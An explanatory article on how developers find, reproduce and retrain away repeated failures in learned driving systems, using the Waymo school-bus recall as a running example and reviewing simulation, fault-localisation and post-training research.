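# Correcting repeated failures in learned driving systems, and the standard their errors are judged by

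## How a learned driving system decides, and what controlling it means

A learned driving system is software that uses trained neural networks, and not only hand-written rules, to decide what a vehicle does. Some carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while others drive privately owned cars as the owner watches the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that the company ships its self-driving software to 1.3 million cars and runs driverless taxis in three Texas cities.

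In ordinary software, a developer who finds a repeated mistake can usually trace it to specific lines of code and rewrite them. A learned driving system learns much of its behaviour in training, so often there are no such lines, and a change that removes the mistake may worsen driving that was previously sound. Developers therefore need other ways to find, repair and retest failures, and the public, regulators and courts need a standard for judging the errors that remain.

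Many of those errors are lapses of judgement, which are wrong decisions in situations that a careful driver would have handled, whether or not harm follows. Driving past a school bus while children are getting off is a lapse even if no child steps into the road, but a collision that no careful driver could have avoided is not.

### One stop for a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo has had to recall its software over this manoeuvre. How a developer could correct a failure here depends on how the system decides to stop.

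A modular driving system divides the work among a chain of components. A perception component turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, such as a school bus at a certain position with its lamps flashing and stop arm extended. A prediction component estimates where each object will move in the next few seconds, including the child at the bus door. A planner uses both results to choose a path, and a controller carries it out, in this case by braking. Most modular planners use hand-written rules, according to *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers. One such rule might require the path to end before any school bus with its stop arm extended.

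A developer can read what each component passes to the next. If the stop arm is missing from the object list, perception failed and its network needs more training. If the arm is on the list and the car drove on anyway, the rule is wrong or missing, and a developer can quickly correct or add it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the modular design easier to debug, but they also list drawbacks: developers train the components towards different targets, errors accumulate along the chain, and hand-written rules cope badly with the number of situations that occur on the road. For example, the bus rule needs an exception for a police officer waving traffic through, and another for a bus with a broken arm.

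An end-to-end system is a learned driving system trained as a whole, from sensor input to planned path or controls. Elluswamy showed a Tesla taxi in Houston stopping for a school bus, waiting while the children got off and then moving away. By his account, one large network takes in camera video, maps, navigation and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. He said this reduces roughly two billion tokens (units of data) to two. The design does not require an intermediate step that labels the school bus, or a rule about stop arms.

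If that car fails to stop, the developer can change the training examples or the reward used in training. Tesla also trains the same network to produce extra outputs, including detected vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and written reasoning, so a developer can check whether the network detected the bus. This helps locate the fault but doesn't repair it. Elluswamy gave the example of a car that parks too close to the one beside it because it got the geometry wrong, and his remedy was to "fix it up in reinforcement learning or something".

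Tesla gave up the modular design knowing this. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the company used to work that way because it was "so much easier to debug", but found it too difficult to write human values into code. His usual example is a large puddle on a road with a clear view ahead. A car following a rule against entering the oncoming lane would drive through the water, while a sensible driver would go round it.

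Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, handles scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. Both send their output to a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training and that people cannot read directly. They also produce readable representations of objects, attributes and road elements. A separate onboard validation layer then checks each proposed path.

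For the school bus this would give a developer two extra places to work. The readable outputs would show whether the system had identified the bus, and the validation layer could reject any path past an extended stop arm, whatever the network proposed. (This is an inference from Waymo's general description, which does not go into school buses.)

The labels don't separate these designs as cleanly as the companies' rivalry suggests. Chen and colleagues point out that an end-to-end system may well have intermediate outputs, and Waymo sends training signals through its model from end to end. For repairing failures, the more useful distinction is whether anything outside the trained network can change the outcome by itself.

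### How driving gets into the weights

A vehicle's policy is the trained function that maps what it senses to what it does next. It is usually written π_θ(s), where s is the sensed situation and θ stands for the weights (also called parameters), the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. NVIDIA (2026) reports 34 billion parameters for the largest of its Alpamayo driving models.

Imitation learning sets the weights θ using examples of expert driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers record experts driving and pair each situation s with the expert's action a. Training then adjusts θ to minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a), where ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. Human drivers in the recordings mostly stop for school buses, so a policy that copies them closely will mostly stop too, even though developers didn't program the traffic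 code into it.

Chen and colleagues describe two standard weaknesses of behaviour cloning. The first, covariate shift, arises because the method treats every moment as independent of the last, but on the road a small error carries the car into positions that don't appear in the expert's recordings. The second, causal confusion, arises when a policy reproduces the right action from the wrong cue. Suppose that in most recordings another car has already stopped behind the bus. That car's brake lights then predict the expert's braking about as well as the stop arm does, and a policy that relies on them may fail when it meets a bus with no car stopped behind it. Elluswamy had a similar worry about a network that brakes because branches are moving.

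In reinforcement learning, the policy receives rewards or penalties for its actions instead of copying examples, and training shifts the weights towards actions that score well. This needs far more data than imitation, and the policy has to be free to make dangerous mistakes, so developers do it mainly in simulation. In 2023 Chen and colleagues knew of no end-to-end driver trained by reinforcement learning that could compete with imitation. Companies now use it on top of other training. Waymo trains its driver with rewards in simulation, and NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to Alpamayo models that could already drive. The hard part is writing the reward. If it is based only on making progress and avoiding collisions, a car that passes a school bus it should have stopped for still scores well as long as it hits no one.

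Whichever method supplies the signal, the correction lands in the same place. A single step of behaviour cloning looks like this:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ ℓ(π_θ(s), a)

Here η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇_θ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the step moves the weights the opposite way. The car uses the same weights θ in every situation, even though s may be a single bus on a particular street. The combination of weights that responds to a long yellow vehicle with flashing lamps probably also responds to tow trucks and road works. Engineers call these shared weights, and they are why no single line of code makes the car stop.

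It is also why a repair can break other behaviour. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable in the old release and is wrong in the new one. Elluswamy described a "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one thing breaks another, and argued that a large enough model trained on all the data at once avoids it. He added that a developer still needs good evaluation to catch breakages before release, which suggests that such a model does not avoid the problem entirely.

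Many developers add a further step, distillation, in which they train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Waymo and NVIDIA do this because their largest models are too big to run in a car. A correction made in the large model therefore changes how the car drives only if the small network learns it too.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recording without carrying out the plan. If a policy brakes slightly too late for the bus, the recording still puts the car back where the human driver had it at each new frame, so the delay never builds up and the score may look respectable. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next, so the delay builds up and the car ends up alongside the open bus door. Waymo likens open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic doesn't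 react to the car.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give different impressions of the same models. NVIDIA reports that on 1,434 difficult open-loop samples, counting the best of six attempts, the paths of Alpamayo 1.5 Nano lay on average 0.916 metres from the recorded ones and those of the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super 0.911 metres, a difference of half a centimetre. In closed-loop simulation, the smaller model scored 1.37 ± 0.10 and the larger one, tested on 913 scenarios, scored 1.50 ± 0.13. The larger model's lead in simulation is tentative because the margins overlap, but it is barely visible in the open-loop results.

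### Three meanings of controllability

When the aim is to repair repeated failures, controllability means a developer's ability to correct one behaviour without changing the others. A system is more controllable if its developers can, for example, make it stop for school buses without also making it stop for parked coaches. The driving literature also uses the word for two other properties, but a system can have either of them and still be very hard to repair.

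One is obedience to navigation commands. Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, took a leading planner to intersections and gave it commands other than the one the recorded driver had followed. It ignored more than 30% of them, turning left, for instance, when told to turn right. The researchers blame the data as well as the scoring: each recorded scene comes with one command, the one the driver carried out, so a policy can do well in training by reading the scene and disregarding the instruction. Their remedy was a dataset of 14,918 intersection scenarios with every feasible alternative command, along with a score they call the Controllability Measure:

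CM = average over commands c of NAVI(T^c) × PDM(T^c)

T^c is the path the model plans under command c. NAVI is 1 if that path ends on the commanded route and 0 otherwise, and PDM is a composite score for safety, progress and comfort. A path in the wrong direction scores 0 overall, however well it is driven. Training on the new data raised the overall score across several architectures, but a planner with a perfect score could still pass a school bus on every commanded route.

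The other usage comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. In that standard, controllability is whether the people involved, usually the driver, can avert harm by reacting in time once something has gone wrong. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators about its supervised system, comes close to this sense when it ties "system controllability" to monitoring and educating the driver, and argues that safety does not depend on flawless performance. An attentive owner who brakes for the bus averts the harm, but the mistake remains in the weights and can recur with another owner, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to brake.

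### What the companies disclose

Outsiders cannot easily judge how controllable a commercial system is, in the developer's sense, because the companies publish the outline of their designs but withhold much of the detail relevant to correcting failures.

Waymo calls its validation layer non-negotiable and a "hard backstop". It also describes the layer as AI-based, combining techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI with fixed physical limits and traffic laws, so the check is itself partly learned. Waymo does not disclose which parts are fixed code, how often the layer rejects a path, or what the car does after a rejection. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because a car on the road has no refresh button. The argument has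 force, but it also favours Waymo, the company with the longest head start.

Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page describes 48 networks and separate planning algorithms, but Elluswamy describes a single network. His account is more likely to describe the current system, because it carries a date and fits what Tesla wrote to the regulators. In that submission, Tesla describes a core neural network that imitates good human driving and whose path comes from a "continuous probabilistic optimization," which the company considers incompatible with deterministic rules. Tesla also lists "context-aware system limits" among the safeguards, but the submission's overview doesn't make clear whether these are code that acts on the network's commands before they reach the wheels.

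Wayve, a London company that sells its software to carmakers, also trains one foundation model for the whole driving task, as Understanding AI reports. Shirouzu's *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans* contrasts this with the older mixture of AI, coded rules and detailed maps. A funding announcement on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, claims that the system has driven in more than 500 cities without training specific to any of them. If true, this is evidence that the system can drive in many places, but it has little bearing on whether its failures can be corrected. Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* describes the software driver as "designed for safety", which doesn't specify what, if anything, checks the network's path.

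NVIDIA supplies carmakers with two systems that run side by side. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end stack handles the core driving, and a classical stack provides redundancy and guardrails. According to the NVIDIA DRIVE AV product page, Alpamayo is already deployed in the end-to-end stack. But the company's more detailed account, from August 2026, says the published Alpamayo models run only in the cloud, and the first production cars to use distilled versions are expected around the end of 2026 or early 2027. NVIDIA is the most open of the four about its models. Anyone can download the weights, and each planned path comes with a written explanation that could help a developer tell a perception failure from a reasoning failure. The explanation may not always match the model's actions, however. NVIDIA had to train an early model specifically to make the two agree, and reports a 37% improvement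 rather than a perfect match. NVIDIA has not released the 115,000 hours of video used to train its largest model.

RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports a remark by Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, that when the car chooses between its two stacks, it takes the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. Her remark doesn't explain how the car weighs safety against comfort when one stack would stop for the school bus and the other would drive on.

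## Finding a repeated failure and reproducing it

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus's stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a ticket, but Waymo caught the event by monitoring its cars in service. Only later did it recognise the event as the first known case of the fault that led to its recall that December. This chronology comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator.

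One such event gives a developer little information. To repair the system, the developer needs a reproducible failure, meaning a mistake that recurs at a measurable rate in the same kind of situation, and a test case that triggers it on demand.

### Where the first report comes from

On test cars, evidence of a failure often comes from the safety driver, who takes over when the car seems about to do something wrong. Engineers then study the recording around the takeover. This method depends on the driver's judgement, and an early takeover hides what the car would have done next. Some failures also happen too quickly for the driver to take over. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two test cars belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, within four days. Both cars had safety drivers aboard, and in the first case the software had braked needlessly hard for a cyclist alongside.

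Driverless cars need automatic triggers instead. The simplest is a threshold: if the car brakes harder than a set limit, it saves the seconds around the event. Driving smoothly past a stopped school bus would not trigger a recording this way, but a model trained to judge driving might catch the mistake. Waymo runs such a model, called the Critic, on the millions of miles its cars drive each week to flag dangerous, illegal or clumsy driving. Waymo builds the Critic on the same foundation model as the driving model it judges, so both may miss the same things.

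Remote assistance staff, who respond to a vehicle's prompts without steering it, leave records too. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent them the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On video this looks much like the September event, but the remote assistance record shows that a person had given the car a wrong answer.

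A rise in requests for confirmation can also be a warning. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo saw these requests climb well above normal at about 5 pm, as cars waited at darkened traffic signals. It suspended its service 55 minutes later.

Other reports come from outside the company. Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled fault, and the Austin school district reported a series of violations. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph cars passing its stop arms. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation on 17 October, cites media reports as the reason. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that same month while analysing a rise in such events, but the recall report doesn't give the day, so it is unclear whether they found it before the investigation opened.

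In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it had initially learned of each incident. NHTSA asked the same question in a later investigation about school zones, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of its failures Waymo finds itself.

### From one event to a failure type

The developer next searches the fleet's logs for similar scenes, a task known as scenario mining. *RefAV* (2025) tests it with 10,000 descriptions in ordinary language, such as a vehicle turning left through the car's path in the rain. The search must determine whether the scene occurs in each 20-second log, when it starts and ends, and which road users are involved. Vision-language models did poorly when asked directly. According to *SMc2f* (2026), *RefAV* instead has a language model translate the description into a short program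 built from ready-made functions. For the school bus, such a program might find every bus, then keep only the moments when the bus is stationary and the robotaxi goes past.

Such programs miss cases. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) attributes this to ambiguous wording ("passing" and "overtaking" may imply different conditions) and noisy tracks, in which objects vanish or swap identities. A track lists only an object's positions over time, so it doesn't show whether a school bus has its stop arm out. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) instead searches graphs that record the objects in a scene and how they relate. Its example is a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus.

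If the car drove on because its perception missed the stop arm, searching the car's object list for extended stop arms won't find that scene. Relabelling the logs with larger models, which don't have to run in a car, reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The search should also return the occasions when the car behaved well. Twelve failures in 100 encounters with stopped buses would be a different problem from twelve in 100,000. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped bus.

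Grouping the results by what the car did is enough to count failures, but repairing them requires grouping them by cause, which is harder. In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped in front of the oncoming lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) records that Zoox went on to find 62 unnecessary lane crossings at or near intersections. Their causes included mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update in November dealt with only some of them, and Zoox had to issue another in December.

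Sometimes the search finds no similar failures to group, and the developer has to create the other examples. After a Zoox robotaxi drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene in June 2026, the company reviewed its records and found no similar event, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

### Replaying the drive

The cheapest way to bring a failure back is log replay, which means running software on the recorded sensor data of a past drive. For the school bus it would go roughly like this:

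1. Load the sensor data, along with the map and route the car was using.
2. Run the old release and check that it decides to drive on, as it did on the road. If it doesn't, the recording probably lacks something that mattered.
3. Run the new release on the same data, and note at each moment what it detects, predicts and plans.
4. Compare the two releases up to the moment of the mistake.

After that moment the comparison is no longer meaningful. Suppose the old release pulled away at second 6 and the new one plans to wait. The cameras recorded the view from a car that pulled away, so at second 8 the new release receives images from a car passing the bus, even though it planned to wait. The replay shows that the new release would wait at second 6, but it can't show whether the car would have stayed until the stop arm retracted. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali et al., 2023) calls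 this gap between the recorded position and the one the software would have reached "pose divergence".

A partial remedy is to let the car move freely through a simulated copy of the scene while other road users follow their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025) takes this approach because it is realistic and repeatable. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also prefers it for testing, because reactive traffic would mix the driver's errors with the traffic model's.

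But recorded road users can't react. In the Austin incident, another car followed the Waymo past the bus. If a corrected Waymo stays stopped in the rerun, the recorded car behind will drive into it, and the test will show a collision that a real driver would almost certainly have avoided.

### Simulated traffic and rebuilt scenes

Simulated road users solve that problem by braking. The simpler ones follow a rule, such as keeping a safe gap to the car in front, while others learn from recorded traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based road users in an established planning test with learned ones, and reports a better balance of realism, diversity and safety. Learned road users may still keep following the recording when the situation changes. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests for this by making a car depart from the recording and checking whether the simulated drivers respond.

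The simulated car also needs camera and lidar data from places the real car never reached. One method reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from the recorded images and renders it from new positions. This works close to the original route, but further away the reconstruction lacks surfaces that the cameras never recorded. Even moderate errors in the rendered scene could lead a developer to spend weeks repairing a fault that exists only in the simulator. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same planner through 16-second scenes, changing only how the simulator drew another vehicle, and got different results.

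A generative world model is a network trained to produce what the sensors would record next, given what the car does. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and trained it further to generate lidar as well as camera data. Engineers can control the car's actions, the layout of the scene (including signals and other road users) and, through written prompts, the weather or time of day. They can also start from a real event and continue along a route the car never took. Waymo says reconstructed scenes break down on such routes. For the school bus, engineers could follow the recording to second 6, then generate the view from a car that waits, and could repeat this at dusk or in rain.

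Waymo's model also converts ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, so a bystander's footage might become a test case. However, the details the model fills in are plausible rather than recorded. If it draws a school bus's stop arm too faintly or retracts it too soon, the test no longer matches the original event.

### How developers measure realism

For simulated traffic, the usual measure comes from Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge, the public contest that Montali and colleagues introduced. A traffic model sees one second of a real scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, as *UniMM* (2025) explains. The scoring then asks how likely the recorded behaviour was, judging by those 32 versions. It does so for nine features, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road, and combines the results:

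realism = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₉m₉

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) defines each m as the likelihood score for one feature and each w as that feature's weight. It gives collisions more weight than distance because they are critical to safety.

The scores need careful interpretation. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists 0.3985 for traffic that simply keeps its speed and direction, and 0.7145 for its own model, so even very crude traffic scores well above zero. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than one that scored 0.725.

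Raquel Urtasun, who founded the self-driving company Waabi, objects to comparing distributions at all. A simulator and the real world could produce the same number of hard brakes for different reasons, such as imaginary pedestrians in one and tyre fragments in the other. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, proposes rebuilding individual real drives, running the same software release in both worlds and comparing the two paths:

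realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

She reports 99.7% for Waabi's simulator. Pairing is the better idea for investigating a specific failure, but the figure is less informative. The five examples she shows are all successful lane changes and merges, and an average over a whole drive can hide a short, decisive difference. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, a truck that stops one metre too late after 300 metres lowers the figure by at most a third of a percentage point. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) notes that other companies don't share similar measurements. Waymo told Axios that its world model is the most realistic to date, citing internal benchmarks.

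A more direct check for a single failure is whether the old release fails in the simulated scene for the same reason as on the road.

### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose a developer has rebuilt the school bus scene and reruns the old release 50 times, each time slightly varying the car's approach speed, the light and the moment the stop arm extends. The car drives on in 9 of the 50 runs, a failure rate p of 9/50, or 18%. Another 50 runs would probably give a somewhat different number, so the developer also needs an interval. A standard choice is Wilson's:

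(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 50 runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it extends from about 10% to 31%.

Suppose the developer makes a change that has no effect and reruns the scene. The car has an 82% chance of passing once and a 37% chance of passing five times in a row (0.82⁵). The developer needs 16 straight passes to bring the chance of being fooled below 5%, or 29 if the true failure rate is 10%, near the bottom of the interval. The same arithmetic applies to acceptance tests after a real repair. One failed rerun is a little more useful than one pass because it proves that the mistake can occur in the scene, but it is compatible with almost any failure rate.

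The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Fifty identical reruns of software with no randomness provide no more information than one. The 18% also applies only to the mix of variations the developer chose, and low sun or a late stop arm may be rarer on the road. Checking which runs failed can also help. If 25 of the 50 had low sun and all 9 failures were among them, the failure rate is 36% in low sun and zero otherwise, and the developer has a much better test case.

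### Finding the part that failed

In a modular system, a developer can look for the cause of a failure by replacing one component's output with the correct answer, rerunning the scene and checking whether the failure disappears. A simulator makes this possible because it has the true position of every object. *MoDitector* (2025) tried this on failures it had already traced to particular components. Perfect perception removed 89.2% of the perception failures on average, and perfect prediction removed 89.3% of the prediction failures. Correct planning and control removed all the planning and control failures, but this is weaker evidence of the cause, because the "correct" output was to brake immediately, which would prevent many crashes whatever had caused them.

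The component that a substitution test identifies isn't always the one to change. Waymo's recall report gives enough detail to imagine the test on the school bus failure. A new method of predicting other road users led the software to conclude that the car was in the bus's way, and an older feature for not obstructing such vehicles then made the car move off. Substituting perfect perception would probably have changed nothing, whereas a perfect prediction that the bus would stay where it was would probably have kept the car waiting. Yet Waymo describes the remedy as stopping the software from putting the older feature ahead of remaining stationary for a school bus.

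The first odd output in a recording may not be the cause of the failure. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) separates source faults from errors passed on from earlier components, reactions that compensate for an earlier error, and anomalies unrelated to the failure. For example, a sudden brake after a late detection is a compensating reaction, so softening it would make the outcome worse.

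*ROCAS* (2024) changes the scene and the software's settings together. In one simulated crash, the system hit a sedan that was moving at 0.98 metres per second. Its prediction component treated objects as stationary below 0.99 metres per second. The crash disappeared when the sedan moved at 1.2 metres per second, and the repair was to lower the threshold to 0.50. For two other crashes, which it traced to perception, the method found no setting responsible. There may be no such setting if the fault lies in trained weights.

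All of this depends on a scene the developer can rerun. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a method that needs only the incident recording, which is useful when nobody can rebuild the scene. It produces a ranked list of suspected causes, but without a rerun the developer can't confirm any of them by substitution.

An end-to-end system makes substitution much harder because it may have no object list for the planner to read. Many such networks do produce one as an extra output, but correcting that output doesn't change the path if the path comes from the internal numbers and not from the list. In a hybrid like Waymo's, a developer could correct the readable objects while the embeddings still carried the original error. (This is an inference from the published design.)

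The developer can then rerun the scene with a changed input, such as a brighter stop arm or another car already waiting behind the bus, and compare failure rates. If brightening the arm cuts failures from 9 in 50 runs to 1 in 50, the network probably had trouble detecting it. This suggests what kind of example to add to the training data, though it doesn't locate the fault in the weights.

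## Retraining the system on a failure

Once developers know which situations trigger a failure, they usually fix it with post-training, further training of an already capable policy using corrected examples or rewards. The correction can come from recordings of good driving, an expert that labels the policy's mistakes, a driver who takes over, or trial and error in a simulator.

Most of the published evidence comes from simulators. Carmakers and chip companies took part in several of the experiments, but they mainly retrained public research models. They publish little about how they repair the systems they sell or operate.

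### Adding and reweighting examples

The simplest repair is to add recordings of people handling the situation well, such as drivers waiting behind school buses, and to continue the imitation learning. Training then minimises

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

As in behaviour cloning, ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action π_θ(sᵢ) and the expert's action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. The new factor wᵢ sets how much example i counts. If 1,000 of a million examples show a stopped school bus, they make up 0.1% of the total. Setting wᵢ to 50 for those examples raises their share to nearly 5%.

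If the fleet's logs already contain good examples, retraining on them takes little work, since it needs neither a simulator nor new labels. But the recordings show drivers who were waiting correctly. A policy that has rolled forward half a metre is in a position that careful drivers rarely reach, so these examples may not teach it to stop again.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained their planner on human recordings of 272 hard scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded drives. The planner's score rose only from 60.67 to 60.79 out of 100.

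Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, got mixed results from giving two public camera-based driving models extra imitation training. They tested the models on 441 simulated scenes kept out of training, and a scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the recorded route. VaVAM's score rose from 3.9% to 25.2%, which the researchers attribute to its adapting to rendered images and new kinds of road. LTFv6's score fell from 26.5% to 12.8%, even though the average gap between its planned paths and the human ones over three seconds shrank from 4.34 metres to 0.60. A developer who checked LTFv6 only in an open-loop test would have thought the retraining had worked.

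### Correcting the states a policy reaches by itself

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), and tried it on steering in a racing game. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the policy drive and then asks an expert what it should have done in the states it reached. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets it out, round k has three steps:

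1. Drive with the mixture πₖ = βₖπ* + (1 − βₖ)π̂ₖ, where π* is the expert, π̂ₖ is the current policy and βₖ, between 0 and 1, is the expert's share of the control.
2. Label every state s reached in this way with the expert's action π*(s), and add the results to those of all earlier rounds: D = D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₖ.
3. Train the next policy π̂ₖ₊₁ to minimise the sum of ℓ(π(s), π*(s)) over all states s in D.

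The loss is the same as in ordinary imitation, but the examples now include the half-metre roll forward and the expert's response to it. Repeating the rounds matters because a retrained policy makes different mistakes, which take it to new states.

An expert that can label thousands of such states is hard to find. Most researchers use a program that reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator. Da Col and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, in a simple simulator that contains only maps and boxes for vehicles. The expert then labelled the states that the two camera-based drivers reached in reconstructed street scenes. Retraining on these labels raised LTFv6's score from 26.5% to 41.8% and VaVAM's from 3.9% to 37.1%, while the expert itself scored 64.8%.

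After retraining, LTFv6 also caused collisions in more scenes, 23.4% instead of 10.2%. Da Col and colleagues point out that it drove further in each scene and the distance between collisions stayed about the same. Its off-road events nearly halved. So the retraining improved LTFv6's driving overall, but it would not have fixed its collisions.

Simulation took most of the time. For VaVAM, collecting 32 scenes of 20 seconds each took almost nine minutes on eight high-end GPUs, whereas labelling them and updating the policy took about 20 seconds. The whole retraining took 17 hours.

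### Finding a good correction

An expert's label can be wrong. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert common in this research. They took 9,565 states from the two seconds before collisions involving SimLingo, a public end-to-end model that drives from one front camera, and simulated PDM-Lite's plan from each. In 29.6% of them, the plan still led to a collision. PDM-Lite mostly responds to danger by braking along its existing route, which was often not enough so close to a collision.

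The researchers therefore let the expert swerve too, by trying paths shifted sideways in steps of 0.2 metres. They had it take over close to the last moment when it could still avoid the failure. They also showed it only the road users in SimLingo's camera view, because a policy can't learn to react to road users its camera doesn't capture. This produced about 51,000 corrective samples, which they mixed with the original training data at a ratio of three new samples to one old.

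They tested the retrained system on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The success rate, the share of routes finished in time without a violation, rose from 67.3% to 73.5%. On the unfamiliar scenarios of a second benchmark, Fail2Drive, it rose from 55% to 66%. A third benchmark has routes about ten times as long and uses a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. That score doubled from 22 to 44.

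Much of the gain depended on which expert took over and when. When Zhong and colleagues used the unmodified PDM-Lite and let it take over only after an infraction or when the car was stuck, the success rate was 66.7%, about the same as before retraining. The unmodified PDM-Lite drives better than the modified version, completing 92% of the routes successfully against 82%, but it was a worse teacher, probably because some of its corrections came too late or depended on things the camera didn't show.

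Gong and colleagues retrain their planner without an expert. The planner chooses among 4,096 stored four-second paths. After a failed run, their method scores the available paths at each state in the four seconds before the failure for safety, progress, comfort and keeping to the road and route. If the car is still near where the human driver was in the recording, similarity to the human's path also counts heavily. The best path becomes the new training target, and the method discards any state from which no path is acceptable.

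Five rounds of retraining raised the score on the hard scenarios from 60.67 to 83.52. The first round made the planner overcautious. Its collision score improved from 75.6 to 91.4, but its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7, then recovered to 91.8 by the fifth round. The overall gain is good evidence that the method can correct known failures, but because the researchers retrained and tested on the same scenarios, it is weak evidence that the corrections carry over to new streets.

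A correction can also change too much. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) aims for the smallest change that makes a failed path safe. The method searches a bank of human paths, starting with those closest to the failed one, and tests each in the current scene until one causes no collision, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a single four-second plan per scene, training on these targets raised the score from 87.7 to 88.6. Training on the human driver's own paths in the same scenes raised it only to 88.2, although those paths themselves scored slightly higher than the targets. The difference is small, but it supports leaving the sound parts of a plan unchanged.

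The rules for making targets also limit what a policy can learn. *Lao Siji* (2026) retrains openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on states from before its first infraction in each simulated scene. The targets can change the path or restore lost speed, but they never slow the car down, partly because openpilot tended to drift to a stop in simulation and the benchmark penalises slow driving. This method therefore could not teach a car to wait for a school bus, even if it works well on the benchmark.

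### Learning from takeovers

When a safety driver takes over, the recording shows both that something went wrong and how to correct it. Test drives and supervised driving in customers' cars produce this data as a by-product. Driverless taxis don't, since they have no driver to take over.

A driver usually reacts after the mistake has begun, so the first few seconds of a takeover recording show the car's own bad driving, and a policy trained to copy the whole recording would copy that too. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) addresses this using 11,162 takeover segments from real vehicles. It trains a scoring model on expert paths and takeover logs, then replaces the path recorded before the takeover only if an alternative scores sufficiently higher. Imitating the recordings directly raised the closed-loop success rate from 70.87% to 75.30%, while selective replacement raised it to 81.60%. The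 paper also cites World Engine, a project that generated dangerous interactions from fleet logs and reported improvements in road tests.

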